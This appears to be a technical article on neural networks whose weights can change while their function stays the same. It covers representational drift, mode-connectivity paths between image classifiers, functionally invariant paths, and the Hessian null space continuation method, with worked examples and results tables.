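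### How far the results extend to ReLU networks

Braun and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. A network that started from small random weights learned hidden activity that grouped images of the same digit. They then changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted label of every training image to stay the same. They also produced a task-agnostic similarity matrix using only exact symmetries, which preserve all the output scores, so the freedom to change hidden activity does not come only from matching labels alone.

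The noise tests used networks trained from eight random starts, along with four altered versions of each. Three versions used the symmetries of rescaling, zero-output units and duplication. The fourth changed the input weights along directions in which the training images have no component, such as those of corner pixels that are always black.

Input noise harmed only the fourth version, because it activates pixels that the training images never activate. Weight noise harmed the fourth version no more than the original, but raised the test error of the other three faster. Duplication did less harm than the other two symmetries, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, all versions had about the same test error.

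These results match the linear theory, but they come from comparing trained networks with only a few constructed alternatives, so they don't show that the trained networks are the most robust ReLU networks possible. Two of the altered versions also had more units than the original, so some of their sensitivity may come from having more weights to disturb.

### Representational drift in brains

Neuroscientists have observed what looks like a walk through equivalent solutions in living animals, called representational drift. Over days and weeks, the neural activity that a familiar image or place evokes can change gradually while behaviour stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) distinguishes drift from learning and forgetting, which change performance, and from temporary fluctuations that return to an average. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational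 drift* recounts a well-known case in which neurons in the parietal cortex of trained mice gradually changed which places in a maze they responded to most. Decoders fitted to one day's recordings did worse on later days, much as the fixed decoder did during a walk.

Braun and colleagues conclude that drift need not mean that a circuit's function has changed. Their theory also suggests a way to narrow down which kind of solutions a drifting circuit is moving among. If it stays among task-specific solutions, its activity should rotate while its similarity matrix stays the same, whereas among task-agnostic solutions the matrix can change too.

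*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that ran through a figure-8 maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. The correlation in population activity fell from 0.47 between neighbouring sessions to 0.12 between the most distant ones. But the matrices of similarity between 36 positions in the maze had an average correlation of 0.957 across sessions. Allowing a rotation or reflection between sessions raised the average correlation in population activity from 0.334 to 0.979, compared with 0.497 in a shuffled control.

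Task-specific solutions would produce this pattern, but some of the stability may have a simpler cause. Neighbouring positions tend to evoke similar activity in any smooth code for place, and a control that shuffles positions removes that smoothness. The data also don't show how later circuits adjust. In the linear network, W2 has to change in step with W1, or the output will be wrong. Peters and colleagues found that departures from the usual rate of drift were correlated between the four cortical regions they recorded (0.66 on average), but they did not test whether any region's readout compensated for the drift.

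Networks that keep learning drift in a similar way. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, continued training several networks after their performance had stabilised. In a small nonlinear network that reported a position on a ring, the units' preferred positions moved while the similarity matrix stayed stable. For a two-layer linear network with a penalty on large weights, Pashakhanloo calculated the approximate rate of drift:

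D ≈ (η³·γ⁴/16)·(k − 1)·(k + 2 + (n − k)·λ/2)

The formula applies to k relevant input directions of equal strength and variance 1, out of n directions. Here η is the learning rate, γ is the strength of the weight penalty, and λ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs, which is small. The representation of the relevant inputs drifts faster when there are more irrelevant inputs or when they vary more, even though the network has learned to ignore the irrelevant ones. Each new example still changes the weights slightly, and these changes accumulate along the solution set. An experimenter could test this in animals by varying the number of distractors.

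How a network learns also affects how much it drifts. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on sequences of tasks. When training included stored examples from earlier tasks, a recurrent network retained almost all of its 18 tasks, but the correlation between its early and late activity on one of them fell to 0.59. Image classifiers trained this way also drifted, although their similarity structure changed much less than the activity of individual units. Strongly restricting changes to important weights almost stopped the drift, but those classifiers learned later tasks poorly.

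Drift in a brain can also arise without movement through weight space. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals sample what they see. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* presents a model in which neurons change their tuning because they become easier or harder to excite. Drift can also depend on the stimulus. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (Marks and Goard, 2021) found that many neurons in mice responded consistently to moving gratings for weeks but less consistently to a natural film. A random rotation of the whole population's activity would have disturbed both responses. Any account of drift as a walk through weight space must therefore explain why activity changes more in some directions than in others.

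## Paths of equal performance between image classifiers, 2018 to 2024

The methods for moving a network through equivalent solutions grew out of research on how the loss changes between two trained networks and on how to make networks more accurate or easier to adapt.

Until 2018, researchers usually assumed that each training run ends at the bottom of its own valley in the loss. Their evidence was that averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network that performs terribly, so the loss must rise along the straight line between them. Two groups then independently found that a curved path can connect the networks while avoiding this high loss. Researchers call this finding mode connectivity, where a mode is one of the low-loss settings of the weights that training reaches.

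### Training the bend in a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, left the two trained networks as they were and trained only the curve between them. If A and B are the weights of the two networks, one of their curves is

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·A + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·B

The curve starts at A when t = 0, ends at B when t = 1, and bends toward a third set of weights, θ. Each training step picked a random t, calculated the loss of the network φ(t) on a batch of training images, and adjusted θ to lower that loss. One pass through the data usually took less than 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training.

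The two-weight network from the first section shows how one bend can be enough. The network doubles its input at both (1, 2) and (4, 0.5). Halfway along the straight line between them, at (2.5, 1.25), it multiplies its input by 3.125. Along the curve with θ = (1.5, 0.75), the multiplier stays between 1.96 and 2.

Garipov and colleagues found the same contrast in large image classifiers. The table gives test errors in percent. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, so random guessing gives an error of 99 percent, compared with 90 percent on CIFAR-10.

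| Network and images | Endpoints | Worst point on the straight line | Worst point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9–7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.6–5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.5–4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.4–29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

They also tried paths made of two straight segments that meet at a trained bend. These worked about as well, except that the Wide ResNet's test error reached 10.4 percent at the worst point. More than one such path can connect the same two networks. Two paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 units apart in weight space, even though both bends started training from the same point. The endpoints were 50 units apart.

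Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method for finding the easiest route between two states of a molecule. They placed a chain of networks on the straight line between two trained networks and moved each one in the chain downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, which kept it from sliding toward either end. After each round they spaced the networks evenly again. They occasionally added networks where the loss between two neighbours was much higher than expected from the losses of those neighbours.

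Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture. Paths can be joined end to end, so nine are enough to connect all ten networks. For a DenseNet with 40 layers on CIFAR-10, the training loss rose from 0.0008 at the endpoints to 0.0046 at the highest point of the path, and the test error rose from 5.6 to 6.0 percent. The barrier was larger for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, where the training loss rose sevenfold, from 0.043 to 0.298, and the test error rose from 30.3 to 32.4 percent. An untrained network has a loss of about 4.6 on that task, which is why they could still describe the barriers as essentially absent. A sevenfold rise would fail the stricter standards of a walk that must preserve outputs.

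### How a spare unit opens a path

Draxler and colleagues suggest that these paths exist because modern networks have more units than they need. Their example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden units. Swapping the units gives an equivalent network, but every continuous path to it passes through networks that get at least one of the four inputs wrong. With a third unit, the swap becomes possible:

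1. The spare unit, whose outgoing weight is zero, copies the second unit's incoming weights. The second unit's outgoing weight then moves gradually to the spare.
2. The second unit now has no effect on the output, so it can copy the first unit's incoming weights and take over its outgoing weight.
3. The first unit is now free to take over from the spare.

We can use the same trick to get from (1, 2) to (−1, −2) without changing the function, which no walk can do in the original two-weight network. We add a second hidden unit with an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 0. We then lower w2 from 2 to 0 while lowering the new unit's outgoing weight from 0 to −2, which keeps the output at 2x. With w2 at 0, we can change w1 from 1 to −1 without affecting the output. Finally, we lower w2 to −2 while raising the new unit's outgoing weight back to 0. Whether two solutions are connected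 therefore depends on the size of the network as well as on the function.

Separately trained networks usually differ by more than the order of their units. Among the ResNets and DenseNets that Draxler and colleagues compared, each network misclassified at most 70 percent of the images that another got wrong. The swapping argument makes it plausible that spare capacity helps, but it does not explain why paths exist between networks that compute different functions.

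*Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* (2026) extends the idea of low-loss paths between trained networks to networks that represent the quantum states of many particles. Han and colleagues describe how researchers reorder the units of two networks so that they match, which can make even the straight line between the networks a low-loss path. Researchers can then merge the networks by combining their weights.

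### Equal accuracy does not mean equal outputs

The 2018 paths hold performance fixed, which is the weakest of the three kinds of equivalence in the first section. Garipov and colleagues show that accuracy alone is easy to preserve. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights of all n layers by a positive number t multiplies every output score by tⁿ, so the highest score stays the highest. One can therefore scale one network's weights down almost to zero and scale another's up from there, and every network on the way has the accuracy of one of the endpoints. (The construction also works with biases if one scales them suitably.) The training loss rises sharply along such a path, so the trained curves are more interesting because they also keep the loss low.

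The networks on the trained curves still give different answers. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network farther along the curve. Averaging helps only if the two networks make different errors. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the error of the averaged predictions began to fall when the second network was about 10 percent of the way along the curve. From 40 percent onward, it was as low as when the two endpoints were averaged. Garipov and colleagues concluded that the networks had meaningfully different representations, although they had measured only predictions.

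They then used this variety to build better classifiers from a single starting network. Near the end of training, they repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps and saved a network each time the steps were smallest. Two of the saved networks disagreed on 14.6 percent of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 20.0 percent for two separately trained ones. Combining the saved networks lowered the error from 21.5 to 20.2 percent with the same amount of computation as training one network. This method resembles a walk from an anchor, but the steps came from ordinary training, and the outputs were not constrained to stay close to the anchor's.

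So if a feature of a classifier disappears along one of these paths, the feature may have been unnecessary for computing the anchor's function, or the network may now compute a different function with similar accuracy. In either case, the disappearance would refute a claim that every accurate classifier has the feature, but not a claim about training.

### Paths between networks that use different cues

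In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether paths of equal performance can also connect networks that reach the right answer for different reasons. For example, one network might recognise a cow by its shape and another by the grass behind it.

They define a mechanism in terms of the network's inputs. They assume that independent factors, such as shape and background, generate each image. A network is invariant to a factor if changing that factor at random does not raise the average loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of factors.

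To control which factors a network used, Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard images. In CIFAR-10 the cue was a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position depended on the correct label. In CIFAR-100 the box's colour also depended on the label. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing, using a fixed type for each class. Networks tend to learn the easiest useful feature, so when the cue reliably matched the label, they learned it and ignored the rest of the image. The team could then test any network on images without the cue, with a randomly chosen cue, or with the right cue on the wrong image.

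Lubana and colleagues could connect a network that used the cue to one that did not by a curved path of the kind that Garipov and colleagues trained, but not by a straight line, even after reordering the units to match. Accuracy stayed high along the curve on the kind of images used to train it, but varied along it when they randomised the cue or replaced the image. The networks along the path therefore used different information while performing equally well on the original kind of images. The existence of some path is less surprising, since a 2021 theorem by Simsek and colleagues, which Lubana and colleagues cite, guarantees one for certain smooth networks with at least one more unit in each layer than the task needs.

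Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two trained networks, even after accounting for symmetries, then the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove that, in a simplified setting with one hidden layer, two networks that rely on features of different complexity cannot have a straight low-loss path between them. This result is close to the converse of the conjecture, so it does not establish the conjecture itself.

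The converse also has exceptions, as they acknowledge. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, and a linear model has to output their shared value. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input, and (0, 1) use only the second. Every weighted average of the two, such as (0.5, 0.5), is also correct, so a straight path connects models that use different inputs.

### Using a barrier to change what a network relies on

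The conjecture matters in practice because people often try to correct unwanted behavior in a network by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on clean data. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks that used the cue on images without it. With small or medium training steps, the new network usually stayed connected to the old one by a straight low-loss path, and it kept using the cue. With large steps, a loss barrier appeared between the two and the network stopped using the cue, but steps that large can also destroy much of what the network had learned before.

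Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, minimises the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary loss on 2,500 images without cues;
- a barrier term, which picks a random point on the straight line between the new network and the old one and pushes the loss there, on images with cues, toward 1;
- an invariance term, which brings the average hidden activity for each class closer together for images with and without cues.

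The table shows accuracies in percent for networks originally trained on data with the cue in 70 percent of images. In the last column, the cue was correct but the image came from another class, so a high score means the network still relies on the cue.

| Images and method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
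| CIFAR-10, connectivity-based | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, connectivity-based | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100, without the barrier term | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |

On CIFAR-10 the method almost removed the effect of the cue and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 a correct cue still raised accuracy from 38.5 to 66.7 percent, so the network still relied on the cue, though less than before. The barrier term was very important on CIFAR-100, while on CIFAR-10 the invariance term achieved much of the reduction without it.

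Creating a barrier alone can also leave the network dependent on the cue. When the team removed the invariance term on Dominoes, accuracy with a correct cue fell to 28.2 percent, compared with 74.6 percent without any cue, because the network had learned to avoid the answer that the cue indicated. These results support the view that barriers and changes of mechanism often occur together, but they are weaker evidence for the conjecture itself because the method deliberately creates both.

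### What invariance leaves out

The definition is useful for predicting how a classifier will behave when backgrounds or other cues change, but it doesn't cover how a network computes its answer from the information it uses. Some of the hand-written networks in the first section detect permutations by sorting, and others by counting. If a sorting network and a counting network give the same answer on every list, no change to the input can distinguish them. Someone who wants to know the algorithm would consider the two different, but Lubana and colleagues would count them as mechanistically similar, as they explicitly do for rescaled networks, whose hidden activity can differ greatly.

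Any two networks that compute the same function on every input are similar by this definition. Taken literally, the conjecture therefore implies that a straight low-loss path always connects two such trained networks, after accounting for symmetries, even if they use different algorithms. Lubana and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments compared networks that behave differently on altered images and so compute different functions.

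The definition also depends on the list of factors. A test that varies only the box and the underlying image can't detect that two networks respond differently to brightness, for example. Because such tests use the average loss, they can also miss changes that cancel out. When a walk matches outputs on a probe set, these tests are most useful for checking inputs outside that set.

### Curvature along a connecting path

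In 2022, participants in a short research project on AI alignment proposed using these paths for interpretation. They called the set of best-performing networks a ridge and hoped to find networks on it that were easier to understand. For example, if they moved along the ridge to a network in which all of one unit's outgoing weights were zero, they could delete that unit and study a simpler network.

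To find directions that stay on the ridge, they used the Hessian of the loss to look for directions of zero curvature. But zero curvature at a point does not guarantee that the loss stays constant in that direction. For example, 3x² + y⁴ has zero curvature along y at its minimum, but any step along y from there raises the loss.

They repeated the curve-finding method of Garipov and colleagues on a classifier with about 270,000 weights. At points along the curve, they estimated the Hessian's effect in three directions: along the straight line between the endpoints, toward the bend, and along the curve. They had expected the effect along the curve to be zero. It was smaller than in the other two directions but not zero, and they thought noise might be the cause. Some curvature should also be expected because the loss along a trained curve is only approximately constant. The project lacked the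 computing power for a fuller analysis and did not produce a network that was easier to interpret. It also used the curvature of the training loss, so even following the ridge of that loss exactly could have changed the network's outputs.

### Functionally invariant paths

In *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths* (2022), Raghavan, Tharwat and colleagues built a path step by step from one trained network, without needing a second. They chose each step so that the outputs changed little. They published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

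The method needs a way to measure a step by its effect on the outputs. Let dw be a small change in the weights and J the Jacobian. The squared change in the outputs is then approximately

dwᵀ·g·dw, where g = JᵀJ

For several inputs, g is the average of the matrices for the individual inputs. In geometry, a matrix that assigns lengths to small steps in this way is called a metric. With this metric, two networks are close if they give similar outputs, however much their weights differ.

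At the anchor (1, 2) of the two-weight network, the steps (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.2) have the same ordinary length. For an input of 1, the metric gives squared output changes of 0.16 for the first step and 0 for the second. The actual outputs are 2.42 and 1.98, so the second step keeps the output much closer to its original value of 2.

Many steps may preserve the outputs about equally well, so Raghavan and colleagues add a secondary goal, expressed as a loss L that the path should lower. Each step minimises

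dwᵀ·g·dw + β·(dw·∇L)

among all steps of a fixed length. Here ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and β sets how much weight the secondary goal gets. If β is small, the step stays close to the null space and the secondary goal decides which way to go within it. If β is large, the step may sacrifice some of the original outputs to make faster progress.

For example, let L be half the sum of the squared weights. At (1, 2), the output-preserving directions are (1, −2) and its opposite. The first lowers L, so when β is small, w1 increases and w2 decreases along the path toward (√2, √2), the smallest positive weights that still double the input.

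Computing the full metric g is impractical for large networks because a network with one million weights would need a g with a trillion entries. Raghavan and colleagues therefore approximate the best step by sampling small changes to the weights and improving them with gradient descent.

The choice of L determines what the path is for. They used the method for three purposes:

- **Continual learning:** L is the loss on a new task, so the network learns that task while keeping its outputs on earlier ones.
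- **Sparsity:** L favours networks in which many weights are zero, which need less memory.
- **Robustness:** the search looks for networks that small, deliberate changes to an input are less likely to mislead.

In the main continual-learning experiment, two vision transformers learned five tasks in sequence, each of which was to sort CIFAR-100 images into ten classes. Ordinary fine-tuning on one task after another tends to erase what a network learned from the earlier ones. With the functionally invariant path, average accuracy after all five tasks was 91.2 percent for the smaller transformer, ViT-Base, and 89.3 percent for the larger ViT-Huge. ViT-Base reached 94.5 percent when it trained on all five tasks at once, 3.3 percentage points higher than when it learned them in sequence.

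With ViT-Base, the method took about 3.5 hours per task on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.5 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. With ViT-Huge on a larger card, it took 4.8 hours, compared with 3.9. Raghavan and colleagues also applied the method to the language model BERT and to convolutional image classifiers, and report results comparable to the best existing methods for both continual learning and sparsity.

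All of these experiments moved networks to improve them. Caltech's *new algorithm enables neural networks to learn continuously* presents the method as a way to modify a network without losing what it has learned, and two of the researchers co-founded a company to develop it. Raghavan and colleagues took inspiration from representational drift in brains, and they studied a connected set of networks instead of a single network. But they judged the networks on a path by how well they met the chosen goals, and did not check whether an explanation of the original network still held farther along the path.

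That difference in purpose affects how much error is acceptable along a path. Each step limits the output change from the previous network, but the rule above doesn't correct accumulated errors. In the two-weight example, a second step would start from an output of 1.98 and limit the change from that value, not from the original 2. Raghavan and colleagues note that a path could even let performance on the first task decline at a constant rate. This is acceptable if the network gains a useful ability in return, but it would undermine a test of an interpretation, because a change inside the network might reflect a change in its function. Huang and colleagues later used the same matrix JᵀJ, known as the Gauss–Newton operator, to choose directions, and added a restoration step that brings the outputs back to the anchor's.

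## Hessian null space continuation: how the method works and scales

Huang and colleagues introduced Hessian null space continuation (HNC) in September 2026. It chooses directions much as a functionally invariant path does, but it restores the outputs after every step and undoes the step if the outputs are still too far from the anchor's.

### One iteration

A walk needs an anchor, a probe set and a loss ceiling, which is the highest loss the walk may reach. HNC first computes the null space at the anchor and then repeats four operations:

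1. **Null-space step:** move the weights a small distance in a direction from the null space.
2. **Restoration:** take a few steps of gradient descent on the function-matching loss, which bring the outputs closer to the anchor's.
3. **Check:** if the loss is below the ceiling, keep the new weights. Otherwise go back to the previous weights and shorten the next step.
4. **Recomputation:** after a rejected step, and also at regular intervals, compute the null space again at the current weights.

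In the two-weight network, a null-space step of 0.1·(1, −2) from the anchor (1, 2) leads to (1.1, 1.8), which multiplies the input by 1.98 instead of 2. For an input of 1, the slope of the function-matching loss there is −0.02·(1.8, 1.1) = (−0.036, −0.022). One restoration step subtracts 0.2 times this slope from the weights and gives (1.1072, 1.8044), whose product is 1.998. This reduces the error from 0.02 to about 0.002. The hidden activity is now 1.107, compared with 1 at the anchor.

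The null-space step causes an error because the curve of solutions bends. Moving by t(1, −2) gives the product (1 + t)(2 − 2t) = 2 − 2t². This has no linear term in t, so the error is tiny for small steps but grows with the square of their size. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) stated the general rule that moving in the null space of the Jacobian changes a network's function only at second order. It also noted that the null space depends on the weights.

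HNC therefore has to recompute the flat direction, which is about (1, −1.63) at the restored weights instead of (1, −2). A second step of the same length gives a product of 1.976 in the new direction and 1.937 in the old one. Ten steps of 0.1·(1, −2), without restoring the weights or recomputing the direction, would end at (2, 0), where the output is always zero.

An undirected walk follows a random direction. For their recurrent network, Huang and colleagues drew one random direction per walk and projected it onto the null space each time they recomputed that space, so that the walk kept going roughly the same way. They halved the step size after a rejected step and raised it by 10 percent after an accepted one. In these walks they applied the ceiling to the task error, but the restoration steps still used the function-matching loss.

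### Prediction and correction

"Continuation" comes from numerical analysis, where it means following a solution as a problem gradually changes. The standard approach predicts the next point on the curve of solutions from the current one, then corrects the prediction. *Preconditioned Pseudo-Time Continuation for Parameterized Inverse Problems* (Hart, Alexanderian and van Bloemen Waanders, 2025) applies continuation to estimating an unknown quantity from measurements. The best estimate depends on other, uncertain settings of a physical model, and the aim is to find how it changes with them.

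Hart and colleagues' predictor moves the estimate along the tangent of the curve, and their corrector is Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to jump to the nearby minimum. The corrector keeps errors from accumulating from step to step, and they usually need only one or two corrections per step. In HNC, the null-space step is the predictor and restoration is the corrector.

But Hart and colleagues assume that all eigenvalues of their Hessian are positive, so each setting has only one solution nearby and there is only one curve to follow. A large network's set of equivalent solutions extends in a huge number of directions, and HNC has to choose among them.

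HNC also corrects with gradient descent, which is simpler than Newton's method but slower. Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, and the largest eigenvalue limits that size. An output error associated with an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller than the largest therefore shrinks about a thousand times more slowly. One correction was nearly enough in the two-weight network because its Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

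### Why the curvature reduces to JᵀJ

Let r be the list of differences between the current outputs and the anchor's outputs on the probe set. Ignoring the constant from averaging, the function-matching loss is half the sum of the squares of r. Its slope is Jᵀr, and differentiating again gives

Hessian = JᵀJ + Σ rₖ·∇²rₖ

where ∇²rₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of the k-th difference. The second term vanishes at the anchor, as the first section noted. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same fact for a small transformer that fits its task perfectly.

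Farther along the walk the differences are small but not exactly zero. HNC continues to use JᵀJ, or G for short, because G never has negative eigenvalues. In the two-weight network at (1.1, 1.8),

G = [[3.24, 1.98], [1.98, 1.21]]

and its smaller eigenvalue is still exactly zero. The full Hessian has 1.96 in place of 1.98, which makes its smaller eigenvalue about 0.018. If the product were slightly above 2 instead, that eigenvalue would be negative. A search for the smallest eigenvalues would then find a direction in which the loss curves downward, and the outputs would change along it.

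Real networks rarely have a clear boundary between flat and sharp directions. In the recurrent network, which has 4,611 weights, the eigenvalues decline smoothly. If "flat" means an eigenvalue below 10⁻⁷ times the largest one, 36.9 percent of the directions are flat. With a threshold of 10⁻³, 95.8 percent are. Huang and colleagues chose a threshold within this range for each experiment. The size of a network's null space therefore depends on how much output change one accepts.

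### Steering a walk

Suppose we want a walk to raise some quantity φ, such as the CKA distance from the anchor. The gradient ∇φ is the direction in which φ rises fastest, but moving along it will usually change the outputs too. One way to derive a compromise is to look for the step d that maximises

d·∇φ − ½·‖d‖² − (1/2μ)·dᵀGd

The first term is the gain in φ, the second is a cost for the length of the step, and the third is a cost for changing the outputs. A smaller μ makes output changes more expensive. Setting the derivative to zero gives ∇φ − d − Gd/μ = 0, so

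d = (I + G/μ)⁻¹·∇φ

where I is the identity matrix. Huang and colleagues reach the same formula by shrinking each part of the gradient according to its curvature. They multiply the part along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1/(1 + λ/μ). A direction with λ = 0 keeps its full share of the gradient, one with λ = μ keeps half, and one with λ = 100μ keeps about 1 percent. They set μ equal to the flatness threshold and then scale the step to the chosen length.

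To raise the hidden activity of the two-weight network for an input of 1, we set φ = w1, whose gradient is (1, 0). Following this gradient directly would raise only w1 and change the output. With μ = 0.05, a hundredth of the larger eigenvalue, the formula gives d ≈ (0.208, −0.396). This step raises w1 but lowers w2 by nearly twice as much, so it stays close to the null space.

The rule that Raghavan and colleagues used for functionally invariant paths leads to almost the same formula. Minimising their expression over steps of a fixed length gives a step proportional to −(G + νI)⁻¹·∇L, where ν depends on that length and on the weight given to the secondary goal L. HNC solves for this step directly instead of approximating it by sampling.

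The formula works only if φ has a gradient, and some useful measures don't. In the vision transformer, Huang and colleagues wanted to lower the highest CKA between any of 13 layers of the anchor and any of the same 13 layers of the altered network. The gradient of this maximum depends only on the most similar pair of layers, and it changes abruptly when a different pair becomes the most similar. They therefore used a smooth approximation that depends mostly on the most similar pairs to steer the network, and reported the true maximum.

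### Working without the full matrix

For a network with 22 million weights, G has about 480 trillion entries. HNC never writes them down. It only needs to multiply G by a given direction v, and it can do this in two stages:

- Compute Jv, the rate at which the outputs would change if the weights moved along v.
- Multiply the result by Jᵀ, using the same backward calculation that training uses to find gradients.

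In the two-weight network, v = (1, 0) gives Jv = 2 and then Jᵀ·2 = (4, 2), which is the first column of G. For v = (1, −2), Jv is zero, so the direction is flat. Each product takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights.

HNC finds flat directions with an algorithm called LOBPCG (locally optimal block preconditioned conjugate gradient), which minimises the Rayleigh quotient, vᵀGv / vᵀv. This quotient is the curvature along the direction v. In the two-weight network, it is 5 for (2, 1), 4 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, −2). LOBPCG improves several perpendicular directions at once. In each round, it combines the current directions, their remaining errors and the directions from the previous round.

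Steering requires solving (I + G/μ)·d = ∇φ for d. HNC does this with the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it using only products of G with vectors. In the vision transformer walks, HNC runs up to 40 iterations per step, starting from the previous step's direction because the solution changes slowly. In these walks, it also calculates each direction at the current weights, so it doesn't need to recompute the null space separately. Martens and Sutskever took a similar approach to training in the earlier paper *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, using curvature without forming the full matrix. They also used damping, which plays a role similar to that of μ.

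The table compares the computing resources the two approaches need. The vision transformer figures are for one Nvidia H200 processor and 512 probe images.

| | Recurrent network, 4,611 weights | Vision transformer, 22 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the full matrix | 85 MB | 1.9 PB |
| Memory for a block of 64 directions | 1.2 MB | 5.6 GB |
| Time with the full matrix | 10 seconds | Months to assemble, then infeasible to decompose |
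| Time without the full matrix | 39 seconds | About 1 second per product and 1 minute per step |

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. For the small network, using the full matrix is faster than the iterative method, and Huang and colleagues used it to check that method. The main vision transformer walks had up to 336 steps, so each walk would take less than six hours at a minute per step.

With 512 images and 1,000 outputs per image, J has 512,000 rows, so at least 21 million directions in the transformer's weight space have no first-order effect on the probe outputs. An undirected walk restricted to a block of 64 of these directions would explore very little of the null space at a time. Steered walks don't have this restriction because the linear system covers all the directions at once.

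### Testing the parts of the method

Huang and colleagues tested each part of HNC by changing or removing it in walks on the recurrent network. This network feeds its hidden activity back into itself at each time step and must remember three binary values.

They first varied the number of restoration steps between 0 and 12 in undirected walks. With the largest null-space steps, the final task loss was 6.6 times the anchor's with no restoration steps and 3.6 times with 12. With the smallest, a few restoration steps were enough to bring the final loss to or below the anchor's. Taking small steps therefore preserves the function better than correcting large ones. This may be because, as in the two-weight network, halving the step size cuts the error per step to a quarter, so the total error halves even with twice as many steps.

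Next they varied μ in walks steered away from the anchor's representation. When μ was 10⁻⁷ times the largest eigenvalue, the representation changed steadily and the task loss stayed close to the anchor's. Larger values changed the representation faster but raised the loss. Without projection, the network stopped performing the task within a few dozen steps, even with restoration on. At 10⁻⁹ times the largest eigenvalue, neither the loss nor the representation changed.

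Recomputing the null space more often always lowered the loss. The benefit was modest for small steps, but large steps required frequent recomputation to keep the loss from becoming very large.

Another way to detect that a null space is out of date is to compare the network's sensitive directions before and after a step. *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this test while adjusting a network after it has learned a new task, so that it also keeps its performance on earlier ones. The method shortens each step until the two sets of directions nearly coincide, then rejects the step if the loss has risen. Tan, Zheng and colleagues found that an earlier version of the test could fail when many of the compared directions contained only noise. The measured similarity was then low even for a step of length zero, so the method kept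 shortening its steps until it stalled. HNC checks the loss instead, which avoids this failure but may not detect that the flat directions have changed until the outputs have already drifted.

A simpler alternative to HNC is penalised training, which uses no curvature and follows the gradient of

φ − β·(task loss)

Huang and colleagues ran penalised training with three values of β and compared it with HNC at four values of μ, using five random seeds and 600 steps for each setting. At the same peak task loss, HNC changed the representation more than penalised training did. Penalised training exceeded the loss ceiling within 20 steps and made nearly all of its changes before the loss fell again.

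This is good evidence that HNC is better at staying within the set of good solutions. It is weaker evidence about which method finds better endpoints, because each run is scored at its worst point. A network that leaves the set and later returns can still be a counterexample to a claim about the task if it ends up equivalent to the anchor, but it doesn't show that a continuous path of good solutions connects the two. The penalty also used the task loss, so penalising differences from the anchor's outputs instead might preserve the function better.

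### Why HNC preserves outputs instead of the task loss

Huang and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the outputs fixed rather than the task loss, which might seem the more natural choice because the network was trained on the task.

Training stops before the slope of the task loss is exactly zero. A direction with no curvature can therefore still slope upward, and a step along it then raises the loss in proportion to the step's length. The function-matching loss, however, has zero slope at the anchor, because the anchor matches its own outputs exactly.

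To measure this effect, the team ran pairs of walks from four anchors. One walk in each pair was meant to preserve the task loss and the other to preserve the outputs. Both took 300 steps in the flat direction along which the task loss rose fastest, with no loss ceiling. The task loss rose about tenfold in the walks meant to preserve it, but stayed within 10 percent of its starting value in the walks meant to preserve the outputs. In the task-loss walks, the slope contributed hundreds of times more to the rise than the curvature did. The test was a deliberately chosen worst case. Penalising the squared difference between the current task loss and its value at the anchor can also remove the problem.

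The second reason is that the task loss can curve downward in some directions. Its Hessian had several hundred negative eigenvalues at every anchor, so choosing the smallest eigenvalues would select those directions instead of the flat ones.

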